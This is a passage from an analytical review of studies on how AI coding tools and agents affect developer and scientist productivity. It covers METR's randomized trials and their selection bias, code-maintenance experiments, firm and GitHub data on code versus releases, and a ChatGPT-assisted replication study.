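If AI had led developers to do more thorough work, the extra time might have been worth it. Developers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Some said AI tempted them to make improvements they would otherwise have skipped. But these developers slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if extra work explained the delay. The researchers examined the code and told Newman they saw little difference beyond a slight tendency toward more tests and comments.

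The trial found no clear signs that AI led to worse work. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes making changes on tasks where AI was allowed and nine minutes on the others, a gap that could be due to chance. All the developers said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, which suggests that they spent extra time before review fixing the AI's mistakes.

The developers knew which tasks allowed AI, so they might have tried harder on the others to beat it. Newman points out that such enthusiasm should fade over a trial of several weeks, but the slowdown didn't. Denicola said that knowing someone might watch his recordings kept him from drifting off. If that helped most when he was writing code himself, with no pauses to wait for an agent, the trial would have made unaided work look faster than it usually is.

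Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort," though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Their mistaken belief that it saved time probably explains some of that, but making a tiring job more pleasant is also a benefit, which completion times don't measure.

### What the authors declined to conclude

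Becker and colleagues expected people to overread the result, and they published a list of claims it doesn't support. They say it doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, since veterans of large, old projects aren't typical, or that AI fails to help people in other kinds of work. It also doesn't show that these 16 developers gained nothing from AI on any task. They expect that AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, which is consistent with the earlier trials.

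The results leave open whether the same tools could have helped the same developers. More practice, better instructions, or a model trained on the project's own code might have made a difference. Cursor typically had a model generate no more than a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) at a time. A system that generated many attempts and chose the best one might have been more reliable, but nobody in the trial used one.

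The result also reflects the AI tools of early 2025. The developers finished most of their tasks in February and March, before the release of Claude Opus 4, and Newman notes that none of them had adopted agents such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might soon speed up developers in this same setting. METR later estimated that ten of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval included no effect.

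## The repeat trial and its selection problem, 2025 to 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect of AI was changing as the tools improved. As in the first trial, it randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that developers listed from their own open-source projects. METR gathered data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories from 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller, newer and less mature. METR also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

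METR published the results on February 24, 2026, and said in the same post that it did not consider them reliable. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks where they could use AI (1.22 times the speed), with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time (1.04 times the speed), with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

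The estimate for the returning developers appears to reverse the result of the first trial, in which tasks with AI took 19% longer. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the trials as independent, suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Better tools could explain the change, but so could the absence of six of the original 16 developers, the lower pay, and the different tasks. The newcomers' smaller gain is also odd, because Becker and colleagues had expected AI to help more on small, new projects. However, the intervals are so wide that the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

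Some posts nevertheless presented the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on the trial, warned that METR had not claimed this.

### The missing developers and tasks

As agents spread among open-source developers during 2025, METR found it harder to recruit and keep participants. A growing share said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour and on tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial was "torn" between helping with the research and continuing to use AI. Developers who stay away tend to expect the most from the tools. If their expectations are even roughly right, the trial underestimates the average gain.

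Developers who took part could still keep individual tasks out of the trial, because they chose which tasks to list before METR randomized them. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had left some tasks off because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to half an hour each.

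| Tasks she submits | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 17 | 15% |
| Nine, leaving out one that AI speeds up | 18 | 16.5 | 8% |
| Eight, leaving out both | 16 | 16 | 0% |

The true saving is 15% in every row, because she does all ten tasks whether or not she submits them. Recruiting a thousand more developers who behave as she does would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be wrong. METR's method would miss even more of the saving, because it averages the logarithms of the times, which gives more weight to large proportional savings. It would find a 24% saving on all ten tasks but still none on the eight she submits.

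METR thinks the pay cut probably made the selection worse, and a simple model shows why. Suppose the developer will do each task anyway, and will use AI if she keeps the task off the list. If she submits it, she earns her hourly pay, but there is an even chance that she has to do the task by hand and loses the time AI would have saved. Submitting it is worthwhile only if

$$r\,(T_h + T_a) > w\,(T_h - T_a)$$

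where $r$ is her hourly pay, $w$ is what an hour of her time is worth to her, $T_h$ is the time the task takes by hand and $T_a$ is the time it takes with AI.

If her time is worth $100 an hour and METR pays $50, she will withhold every task that AI makes more than three times as fast, including the two in the example. At $150 she will submit everything. Real developers probably don't calculate like this, and some just dislike working without AI. One compared coding by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But in the model, lower pay leads developers to withhold the tasks where AI helps most.

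### Unfinished tasks and overlapping agents

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The effect on the result depends on which tasks they dropped. METR compares tasks with similar time forecasts, so dropping a few has little effect if they would have taken about as long as forecast. But if developers gave up mostly when a two-hour task was turning into six hours, the group without AI would contain mostly tasks that went well, and AI would look less useful than it was.

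Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. Many developers were running agents on several tasks at once, according to METR's progress report for February 2026. For example, a developer might start three agents on three tasks that would each take an hour by hand, move between them, and finish all three in 90 minutes, half the total time. She could honestly record 90 minutes for each task, which would make each appear to take 50% longer with AI, or divide the time equally and record 30 minutes for each, which would make each appear to take 50% less time.

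Some developers told METR that they now chose work that suited agents. This task substitution could make AI look more valuable than it is. METR considered this, the unfinished tasks and the unreliable time records less severe problems than the missing developers and withheld tasks.

### A likely lower bound

METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up, and only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. It also thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025.

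That belief rests partly on conversations with participants, and METR acknowledges that the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own speed. The argument from selection is stronger because it requires only that AI help more with the work developers hold back than with the work they submit. Developers don't need to know how much more. In the first trial they were too optimistic on average, but they had some sense of which tasks AI would help with.

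The estimate is probably a lower bound because selection pushes it down, but chance could have pushed it up, and even the returning developers' interval includes a small slowdown. METR says the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias in the average. Selection is a bigger problem for measuring the effect on the most active adopters, who METR says may be the most interesting group.

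### A reanalysis of who gained and where

Using the trial data that METR released, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI reduced completion time by 6% across the whole sample. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

This is the pattern we would expect if METR's argument is right, but the evidence is weak. TFD didn't calculate confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference. The cutoff also favors long tasks, since a 50-minute task cannot qualify even if the developer expects AI to finish it in five minutes.

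To compare developers, TFD used a mixed-effects model, which estimates an effect for each person but pulls it toward the group average, especially if that person completed few tasks. This keeps chance results from looking like large personal gains. The estimated time saving was 7% on average and 25% for the developer who gained the most, equivalent to working 1.33 times as fast.

TFD also roughly estimated the effect of the missing data, using assumptions that deliberately favor a large speedup. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing ones resemble those in the sample that gained most. Adding the seven-point gap between the two kinds of tasks to the overall 6% gives 13% for the missing tasks, and the average of 6% and 13% is about 10%. The same steps applied to the top developer's 25% give about 29%. These two results average roughly 20%, or 1.25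 times the speed. TFD does not present this as its best guess.

Even under these generous assumptions, an estimate can't go far beyond what the sample contains. The developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks described a 90% saving. If such cases are common among the people and tasks that METR missed, the 20% figure is too low, and no reanalysis of the data could show it.

### Six other ways to measure uplift

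METR decided to change the design and listed six lines of research it might pursue. METR itself named the weaknesses of questionnaires and of randomizing by developer. The other weaknesses follow from how each method works.

| Method | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Developers are more willing to follow the rules | A brief trial can miss habits and problems that take months to develop |
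| The same fixed tasks for everyone | Nobody can withhold a task | Set tasks leave out the developers' own projects |
| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Nobody has to switch between working with and without AI | The keenest AI users are even likelier to refuse, and the test has less statistical power |
| Observational data, including transcripts of agent sessions | Nobody has to give up AI | People choose when to use AI, so there is no fair comparison |
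| Questionnaires | They can reach people who would refuse a trial | People have to imagine how long the work would take without AI |
| Tests of agents working alone | There is no need to recruit developers | They measure the agent's ability and not the person's gain from using it |

Higher pay is the most direct remedy. In the simple model above, paying the developer what her time is worth removes any financial reason to withhold a task, however much AI speeds it up. That could get expensive, and it wouldn't help with people who refuse to work without AI at any pay rate. Fixed tasks would solve the problem for everyone who agrees to take part, but they wouldn't show how AI affects experts on projects they know well.

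*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's developers, points out that experiments that let people bring their own work are more realistic but tend to be smaller. As examples, it cites METR's first trial and a study of 19 people in which AI resolved only about half of the developers' real tasks. The other controlled trials of this period mostly used set tasks.

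### Speed now and maintenance later

One worry about AI-assisted code is that the next person to work on it will lose the time its author saved. *Echoes of AI* tested this in an experiment from October 2024 to January 2025. Of the 449 volunteers, 151 submitted working solutions, and 95% of those 151 were professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. The researchers assigned people who liked working with AI to use it and others to work without it, because people are less likely to break the rules if they can work as they prefer. This avoided METR's problem but gave up random assignment. The median time was 30.7% shorter for the 39 solutions written with AI than for the 37 written without it. After adjusting for Java skill with a statistical model, the researchers estimated a time saving of 55.9% for habitual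 AI users, with a plausible range from about 31% to 77%.

The two groups may have differed in ways the model didn't capture, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the difference. The group without AI had more advanced Java developers, which by itself would make AI look less useful. The times are also rough, because nearly half of the participants in the two phases took breaks and the researchers asked them to estimate their working time to the nearest half hour.

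In the second phase, a randomized trial, 75 new participants each extended another person's solution without using AI themselves. They were randomly assigned code that had been written with or without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 for the other code, but the interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code (p = 0.56). The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people to detect a medium-sized effect, so with 75 they could reliably detect only a large one. The results make a large slowdown from inheriting AI-assisted code unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

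Quality scores were also similar, averaging 8.49 out of 10 for solutions that began with AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the others. However, the new developer made an already complicated method worse in 55% of the solutions built on AI-assisted code, compared with 31% of the others. Many of the AI users had left several branches of logic in one method, and the next developer added another. The original program had only about 2,500 lines, and each solution changed hands just once, so the experiment could not test how such problems accumulate over years.

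### An unfamiliar library

Earlier evidence suggested that AI helps most when people don't know the code, so a trial on an unfamiliar library should have found a clear gain in speed. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 developers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, then retrieve records and handle errors when some were missing.

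The researchers randomly chose which participants could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see the participant's code and produce a complete solution to both tasks. They told everyone to work as fast as possible but found no statistically significant difference in completion time. An unofficial summary, *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, puts the AI group's advantage at about two minutes. That group was also a minute and a half faster on a warm-up exercise done without AI, so even this small lead may reflect differences between the participants in each group.

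Screen recordings help explain the result. Some participants asked the assistant as many as 15 questions, and some spent up to 11 minutes interacting with it, The Decoder reported. Shen and Tamkin sorted participants into six groups by how they used the assistant. The fastest group had it write all the code and took 19.5 minutes on average, while the slowest took 31 minutes. The assistant could have finished the job almost immediately, so the time depended mainly on how much work people chose to hand over. A sample of 52 is also too small to rule out a moderate average gain.

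### Trials with agents in 2026

Most of these trials tested older kinds of tools, and controlled trials that compare agents with no AI are still rare. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, published in May 2026, claims that every earlier study of AI's effect on productivity examined code completion or chat. This is too strong, because the developers in METR's first trial often used Cursor's agent mode.

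Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came close to such a comparison in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that could not see it and offered at most five generic lines at a time. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The researchers used the restricted chatbot instead of a group without AI because people in such groups often use ChatGPT anyway. Their results therefore show the gain from an agent over limited help, which is probably smaller than the gain over no help.

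The students had 50 minutes to build a game similar to tic-tac-toe as a web page. Those with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Among those with the agent, students who had done worse on a background quiz submitted code about as accurate as that of stronger students, so its accuracy did not reflect their differences in skill.

Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, using only the chatbot. The students who had used the agent did little better than the others, and after adjusting for how accurate their first version was, they did worse. They also scored much lower on questions about their own code. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the agent gave students a better starting point but left them understanding less of it. In ordinary work, a developer would usually still have the agent for the second task, so the result matters most when the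 agent fails or a person has to check its work.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found a similar drawback with a chat model. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with the model's help, then looked for errors planted in both. Writing took significantly less time with the model, but on average participants searched their own handwritten code 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors. Some of the time saved in writing code may therefore be lost in checking it, though the Java methods were too short to show how much would be lost in a real system.

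Other 2026 experiments have no group working without AI. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), 16 people who already used coding agents all worked with the same agent, and eight of them, chosen at random, also saw a diagram of the project. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers all used Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such studies can compare ways of working with an agent, but they can't measure how much faster an agent makes people.

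## How much of the extra code became finished software, 2025 to 2026

Studies of ordinary work records avoid the selection problem that undermined METR's second trial, and they can track work from the first line of code to a product in use. Three large studies from 2026 found that developers produced much more code after they started using agents. The two that also measured finished software found that it increased far less.

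### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Making software involves deciding what to build, writing the code, reviewing it, fixing the problems the reviewer finds, and releasing the result. If AI speeds up only the writing, the other steps take as long as before.

Suppose a project takes a developer 100 hours, and she spends 30 of them writing code. AI makes her three times as fast at that, so the writing takes 10 hours and the whole project takes 80. She is 1.25 times as fast overall. In general, if coding takes up a share $s$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, then

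$$\text{overall speed} = \frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The MIT economist Mert Demirer, who worked on two of the early Copilot studies, says in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that he hears of developers doing in minutes what used to take a day. Even if this developer could do all her coding that fast, she would be at most 1.43 times as fast overall, because her 70 hours of other work would remain.

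The formula assumes that the other steps don't change. If the AI's code takes ten more hours to review and correct, the project takes 90 hours and she is only 1.11 times as fast. But AI might help with testing or review, which would raise the limit. On a team, a colleague's time can limit the speedup. If every developer writes twice as many changes but the reviewers can't handle more, the extra changes wait in a queue.

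### Code and completed issues at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested whether extra code led to extra output at 718 firms. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software shows managers what their engineers are working on. The data cover about 300 million events, such as commits and calendar meetings, from some 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026.

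Many of these firms track their work in a program called Jira, where an issue is a single job, such as a bug to fix, and an epic groups the issues that make up a whole project or feature. Engineers resolve an issue once the code is running in the product, so resolved issues and epics are a closer measure of finished software than pull requests.

Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, in which firms that never adopted a tool also served as a comparison.

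| Outcome | After coding assistants | After coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Issues and epics resolved | Small increase, not significant | Small increase, not significant |

For agents, the data rule out an increase in resolved work of more than 12%. A gain of 8% or 10% is still possible, so the study doesn't show that agents added nothing. But if the 23% estimate for pull requests is right, at most about half of that gain reached completed work. A machine-learning estimate of how long each issue would take an engineer didn't change either, so firms don't seem to have completed bigger issues instead of more of them.

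Firms could also have taken part of the gain by employing fewer engineers. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but engineering employment could have fallen by as much as 13.8%. If a firm kept its output steady with 10% fewer engineers, output per engineer would rise by 11%, and the issue counts would not show it.

#### Early and late adopters

Chen and Stratton argue that early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without AI, because the time a firm takes to approve new software, including security and legal checks, has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible when comparing two firms that adopt a few months apart, but less so when comparing a firm that buys agents immediately with one that never does. A firm might also reorganize its engineering teams when it buys the tools. Such differences would probably raise both code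 and completed issues, so they don't easily explain why only code increased.

The result depends heavily on having a comparison group. In an analysis with OpenAI, Jellyfish plotted pull requests against AI use at each company, week by week, and found that pull requests per engineer rose from 1.36 to 2.90 as adoption rose from 0% to 100%. This 113% increase is about five times the estimate Chen and Stratton got from the same platform. Some of the gap arises because Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers don't use the tool. Much of the rest probably reflects differences between companies and changes over time that are unrelated to AI.

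Records from a single project are even harder to interpret. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* reports that contributors to vLLM, a program for running language models, merged 38 pull requests a month in 2023 and 797 a month from January 2025 to June 2026. The number of contributors also grew by about ten a month, as one would expect because the project became popular along with language models. Bot accounts opened fewer than 0.2% of the pull requests, which the paper takes as evidence that people drove the growth, but an agent working through a developer's own account would count as a person.

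### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public activity with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot.

They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had a similar record of commits and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers in 2025 used AI without leaving any public trace, and a comparison group from the same year would have included some of them. The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Supervised agents" work while the developer watches, and "independent agents" work on a task alone and return a pull request.

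| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | Sum, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 |

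The widely reported finding that AI raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30% comes from the last column. The 180% is the sum of three effects on commits, which Demirer and colleagues estimated on different people. The autocomplete users adopted Copilot in 2022, and the agent users adopted their tools in 2025, when many of them presumably already had autocomplete. Nobody observed a 180% rise in any one group of developers. The sum is a reasonable rough total, but the separate columns are better evidence.

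Wordier code from agents can't explain the whole pattern, because the gains also shrink between commits and releases, and wordiness affects neither count. Autocomplete shows the same decline, even though developers approve each suggestion.

Demirer and colleagues measured the change in releases relative to each developer's earlier output, so they had to leave out anyone who hadn't published a release in the weeks before adoption. Only 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters remained. This excluded developers who published their first program because of AI, which could make the estimate too low. Releases also vary in size, so a developer who puts more improvements into each one produces more without raising the count. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code adopters, but the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

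#### Developers who adopt when they are about to be busy

People often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, which would make any tool appear to raise output. Requiring the matched developer to be active on the same date only partly corrects for this, because opening one pull request is a weaker sign of a busy month than setting up a new tool.

To estimate how much the timing of adoption could contribute, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products that don't use AI. Commits jumped when developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid version of the site, but they found no lasting effect. After developers adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, commits settled about 23% higher. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so they treat 23% as the most that timing could contribute.

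That could account for much of autocomplete's 36% effect, but less than half of the 109% effect of supervised agents. The authors consider their autocomplete result consistent with the three-company experiments, in which Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests. The comparable figure in their data is 11%, which is within the experiments' wide confidence interval.

#### A model of the bottleneck

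Demirer and colleagues also built a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. If output at one step grows by a factor $G$ while human effort at the next step stays the same, the next step grows by

$$G' = \left[\theta\, G^{\rho} + (1 - \theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly a step depends on the one before it. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how well extra material from the previous step can replace human effort. At $\sigma = 0$, extra material can't replace any effort, so material and effort must grow together. When $\sigma$ is below 1, even unlimited material produces only a finite gain.

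The values that best fit the autocomplete data are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, which makes $\rho = -3$. Starting from the measured 228% increase in lines, applying the formula five times gives increases of 54% for files, 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases. These are close to the measured effects, though a formula with two adjustable numbers should fit five declining values fairly well. Even with an unlimited supply of code, the formula gives only about 9% more releases.

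Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which is above that limit. Demirer and colleagues attribute gains above the limit to agents helping with later steps, for example by summarizing a change for its reviewer. If that is right, the bottleneck will move as agents take on more of the work, and the limit in the 2025 figures is not permanent.

### More apps, but no more users

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month from 2023 until early 2025, and about 100,000 appeared in April 2026. After a long decline, new apps on Google Play reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, though that increase began before agents were common. SourceForge, an older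 site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

Total use of the new apps did not rise with their number. The combined ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat for iPhone and Android and fell for Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly aren't reaching users, and they reject the idea that people are finding apps that suit them better. The second conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still have found a small audience. Three months is also a short time for an app to be discovered, and people have limited attention for new apps, however good they are. As Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, the data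 can't show whether the new apps are worse or the stores are more crowded. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which is a large share of what professional developers make.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

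The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers active in a given month averaged 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The estimate of how much of this increase AI caused depends on the comparison used.

| Comparison | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Average per active developer, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Each developer against her own past, at the April 2026 level of AI use | 1.72 |
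| The same, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 |
| Average effect of adopting AI, after removing the same monthly changes | 1.22 |
| Average effect, using only colleagues who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison | 1.14 or 1.18, depending on the method |

He and his colleagues prefer the 1.46 estimate. It combines an immediate jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a larger gain that grows with the amount of AI code she has written. The evidence for the second part is weaker, because a developer who is getting more done for any reason will also build up more AI code. The two lowest estimates aren't statistically significant at the 5% level. They may also be too low, because they count the company's rapid growth in early 2026 as a change over time unrelated to AI, and AI may have caused some of it.

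Early adopters were almost two standard deviations more productive than other developers before they adopted AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption. Output was flat in the months before adoption, but the researchers can't rule out that the keenest developers changed their habits in the month they adopted AI.

#### What the additional pull requests contained

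He et al. found that pull requests got larger, even though a target based on pull requests invites people to split their work into smaller ones. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

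These checks make it unlikely that engineers were simply gaming the target, but they don't show that the company's products improved twice as fast. The researchers had no release records or issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

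Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, tried to measure how much work pull requests contain instead of counting them. It asked language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change that 41 core contributors merged into OpenAI's public Codex code. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

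### The reviewers' share of the work

After firms in the Jellyfish data adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton see this slower, heavier review as the bottleneck that kept the additional code from becoming finished work. The developer's own completion time does not include this extra work.

The company with the target kept shipping mostly by handing review to AI. Its volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Automated tools reviewed about 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% by the end, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

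Among pull requests that got a careful human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped that review.

Whether that was wise depends on what the reviewers would have caught. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But reviewers also look for problems that take years to matter, such as code nobody else will understand, and the data cover less than a year after the mandate.

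Reviewers can be even scarcer in open-source projects, where nobody can assign them. Scientific American reports that some projects have received more low-quality AI submissions, which use up the core developers' time. It also describes a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper suggesting that AI can lead open-source developers to spend more time writing code and less time reviewing other people's contributions. If so, AI adds changes to review while reducing the time developers spend reviewing.

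### Whether finished software will catch up

Some of the missing output may be late. Useful agents arrived in 2025 and the Jellyfish data end in March 2026, so a firm that adopted them in autumn had only a few months to finish an epic. In the GitHub data, the effect on releases also grew gradually, as one would expect if shipping takes longer than coding. Commenting on an earlier version of the study, Jellyfish also said that many companies use AI on bug backlogs and maintenance because mistakes there do less harm.

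The gains from agents also grew over time, but researchers disagree about why. At the company with the target, developers produced 1.51 times as many pull requests three months after adopting AI and 1.99 times as many after nine. He and colleagues emphasize accumulated use, though they couldn't separate its effect from improvements in the models. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found one as large as those after model releases.

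Demirer and colleagues think better models explain most of the growth. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the effect on commits declined and leveled off during 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The effect didn't grow among developers who took up Copilot in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because developers' habits and the software around the agents also changed during 2025.

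If practice matters most, firms that have seen little benefit so far may catch up by using the tools for longer. Studies that end in early 2026 will quickly go out of date if models matter most. In either case, more code will help only as far as people or tools can check it and put it to use.

### Experienced developers and newer tools

The early Copilot studies mostly found larger gains for novices, though the evidence was weak. Some newer studies suggest the opposite. The clearest is *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), which He and colleagues cite as finding that gains went mostly to experienced developers.

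After engineers adopted AI, pull requests rose 27% in the most junior group, 42% among senior engineers, and 39% among staff engineers, the next level up. The differences among these groups aren't statistically significant, so the results show similar gains for junior and senior engineers. Managers had the largest increase, 86%, probably because they had written little code before and AI let them return to it.

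The GitHub data, which sort developers by activity rather than experience, seem to show the reverse. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers raised their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. But the least active started at an average of 0.4 commits a week and gained less than one, while the most active started at 20.7 and gained about 13. Whether AI appears to help the least or the most active developers more therefore depends on whether a study reports percentages or additional commits.

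Experience probably also matters more with agents. An agent writes a whole change, not just the next few lines, so the developer has to describe what she wants and notice what is wrong with the result. When an agent writes code to retry failed payments, a novice may accept it because it passes the tests, while someone who has run a payment system will check whether it could charge a customer twice. He et al. cite research finding that the ability to evaluate and correct AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers.

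The developers in METR's first trial had both general experience and experience with their particular projects, and they were slower with AI on those large, old code bases. At the company with the target, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. Still, a senior engineer could gain a lot from agents on a new service and very little on the old system she knows best.

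Experienced developers also do much of the reviewing. He and colleagues cite a study that found the extra output from AI left maintenance to a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. A senior engineer who merges 40% more of her own changes may also have to check twice as many of other people's, and a count of the pull requests she writes would include her added output but not the added reviewing.

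## What has been measured among scientists, 2023 to 2026

Scientists are harder to study than software developers because a scientist may work on one question for years and leave only a few papers as a record. The materials paper that MIT disowned had seemed to avoid this problem by following a company's scientists from first ideas to finished products. The remaining evidence comes mostly from randomized trials of short or narrow tasks and from studies of publication records. The publication studies cover millions of papers, but the scientists in them weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

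### Checking published results with ChatGPT

Some social science journals require authors to supply their data and code so that others can check the results. Checking a paper takes skilled people and costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether ChatGPT could help with these checks.

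Seven one-day events between February and November 2024 involved 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. Participants were randomly sorted into 103 teams of about three, and each team was randomly assigned to one of three conditions. Some teams worked without AI. Others could use ChatGPT however they liked, with that year's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. In the third condition, ChatGPT led the work and team members had to pass everything through it. They could not read the paper, the data or the code themselves, and could run only code that ChatGPT gave them.

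Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected numbers by running the paper's code, look for errors, and propose two new analyses to test whether the findings held up. Errors that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in constructing the main variable, counted as major.

| | No AI (33 teams) | ChatGPT assisting (35 teams) | ChatGPT leading (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
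| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good new analyses | 88% | 86% | 63% |

ChatGPT made no detectable difference to how many teams reproduced the numbers or how quickly they did it. There was little room for improvement, since nearly every team without AI succeeded and the organizers had already reproduced the same results with only small fixes, such as changing file paths.

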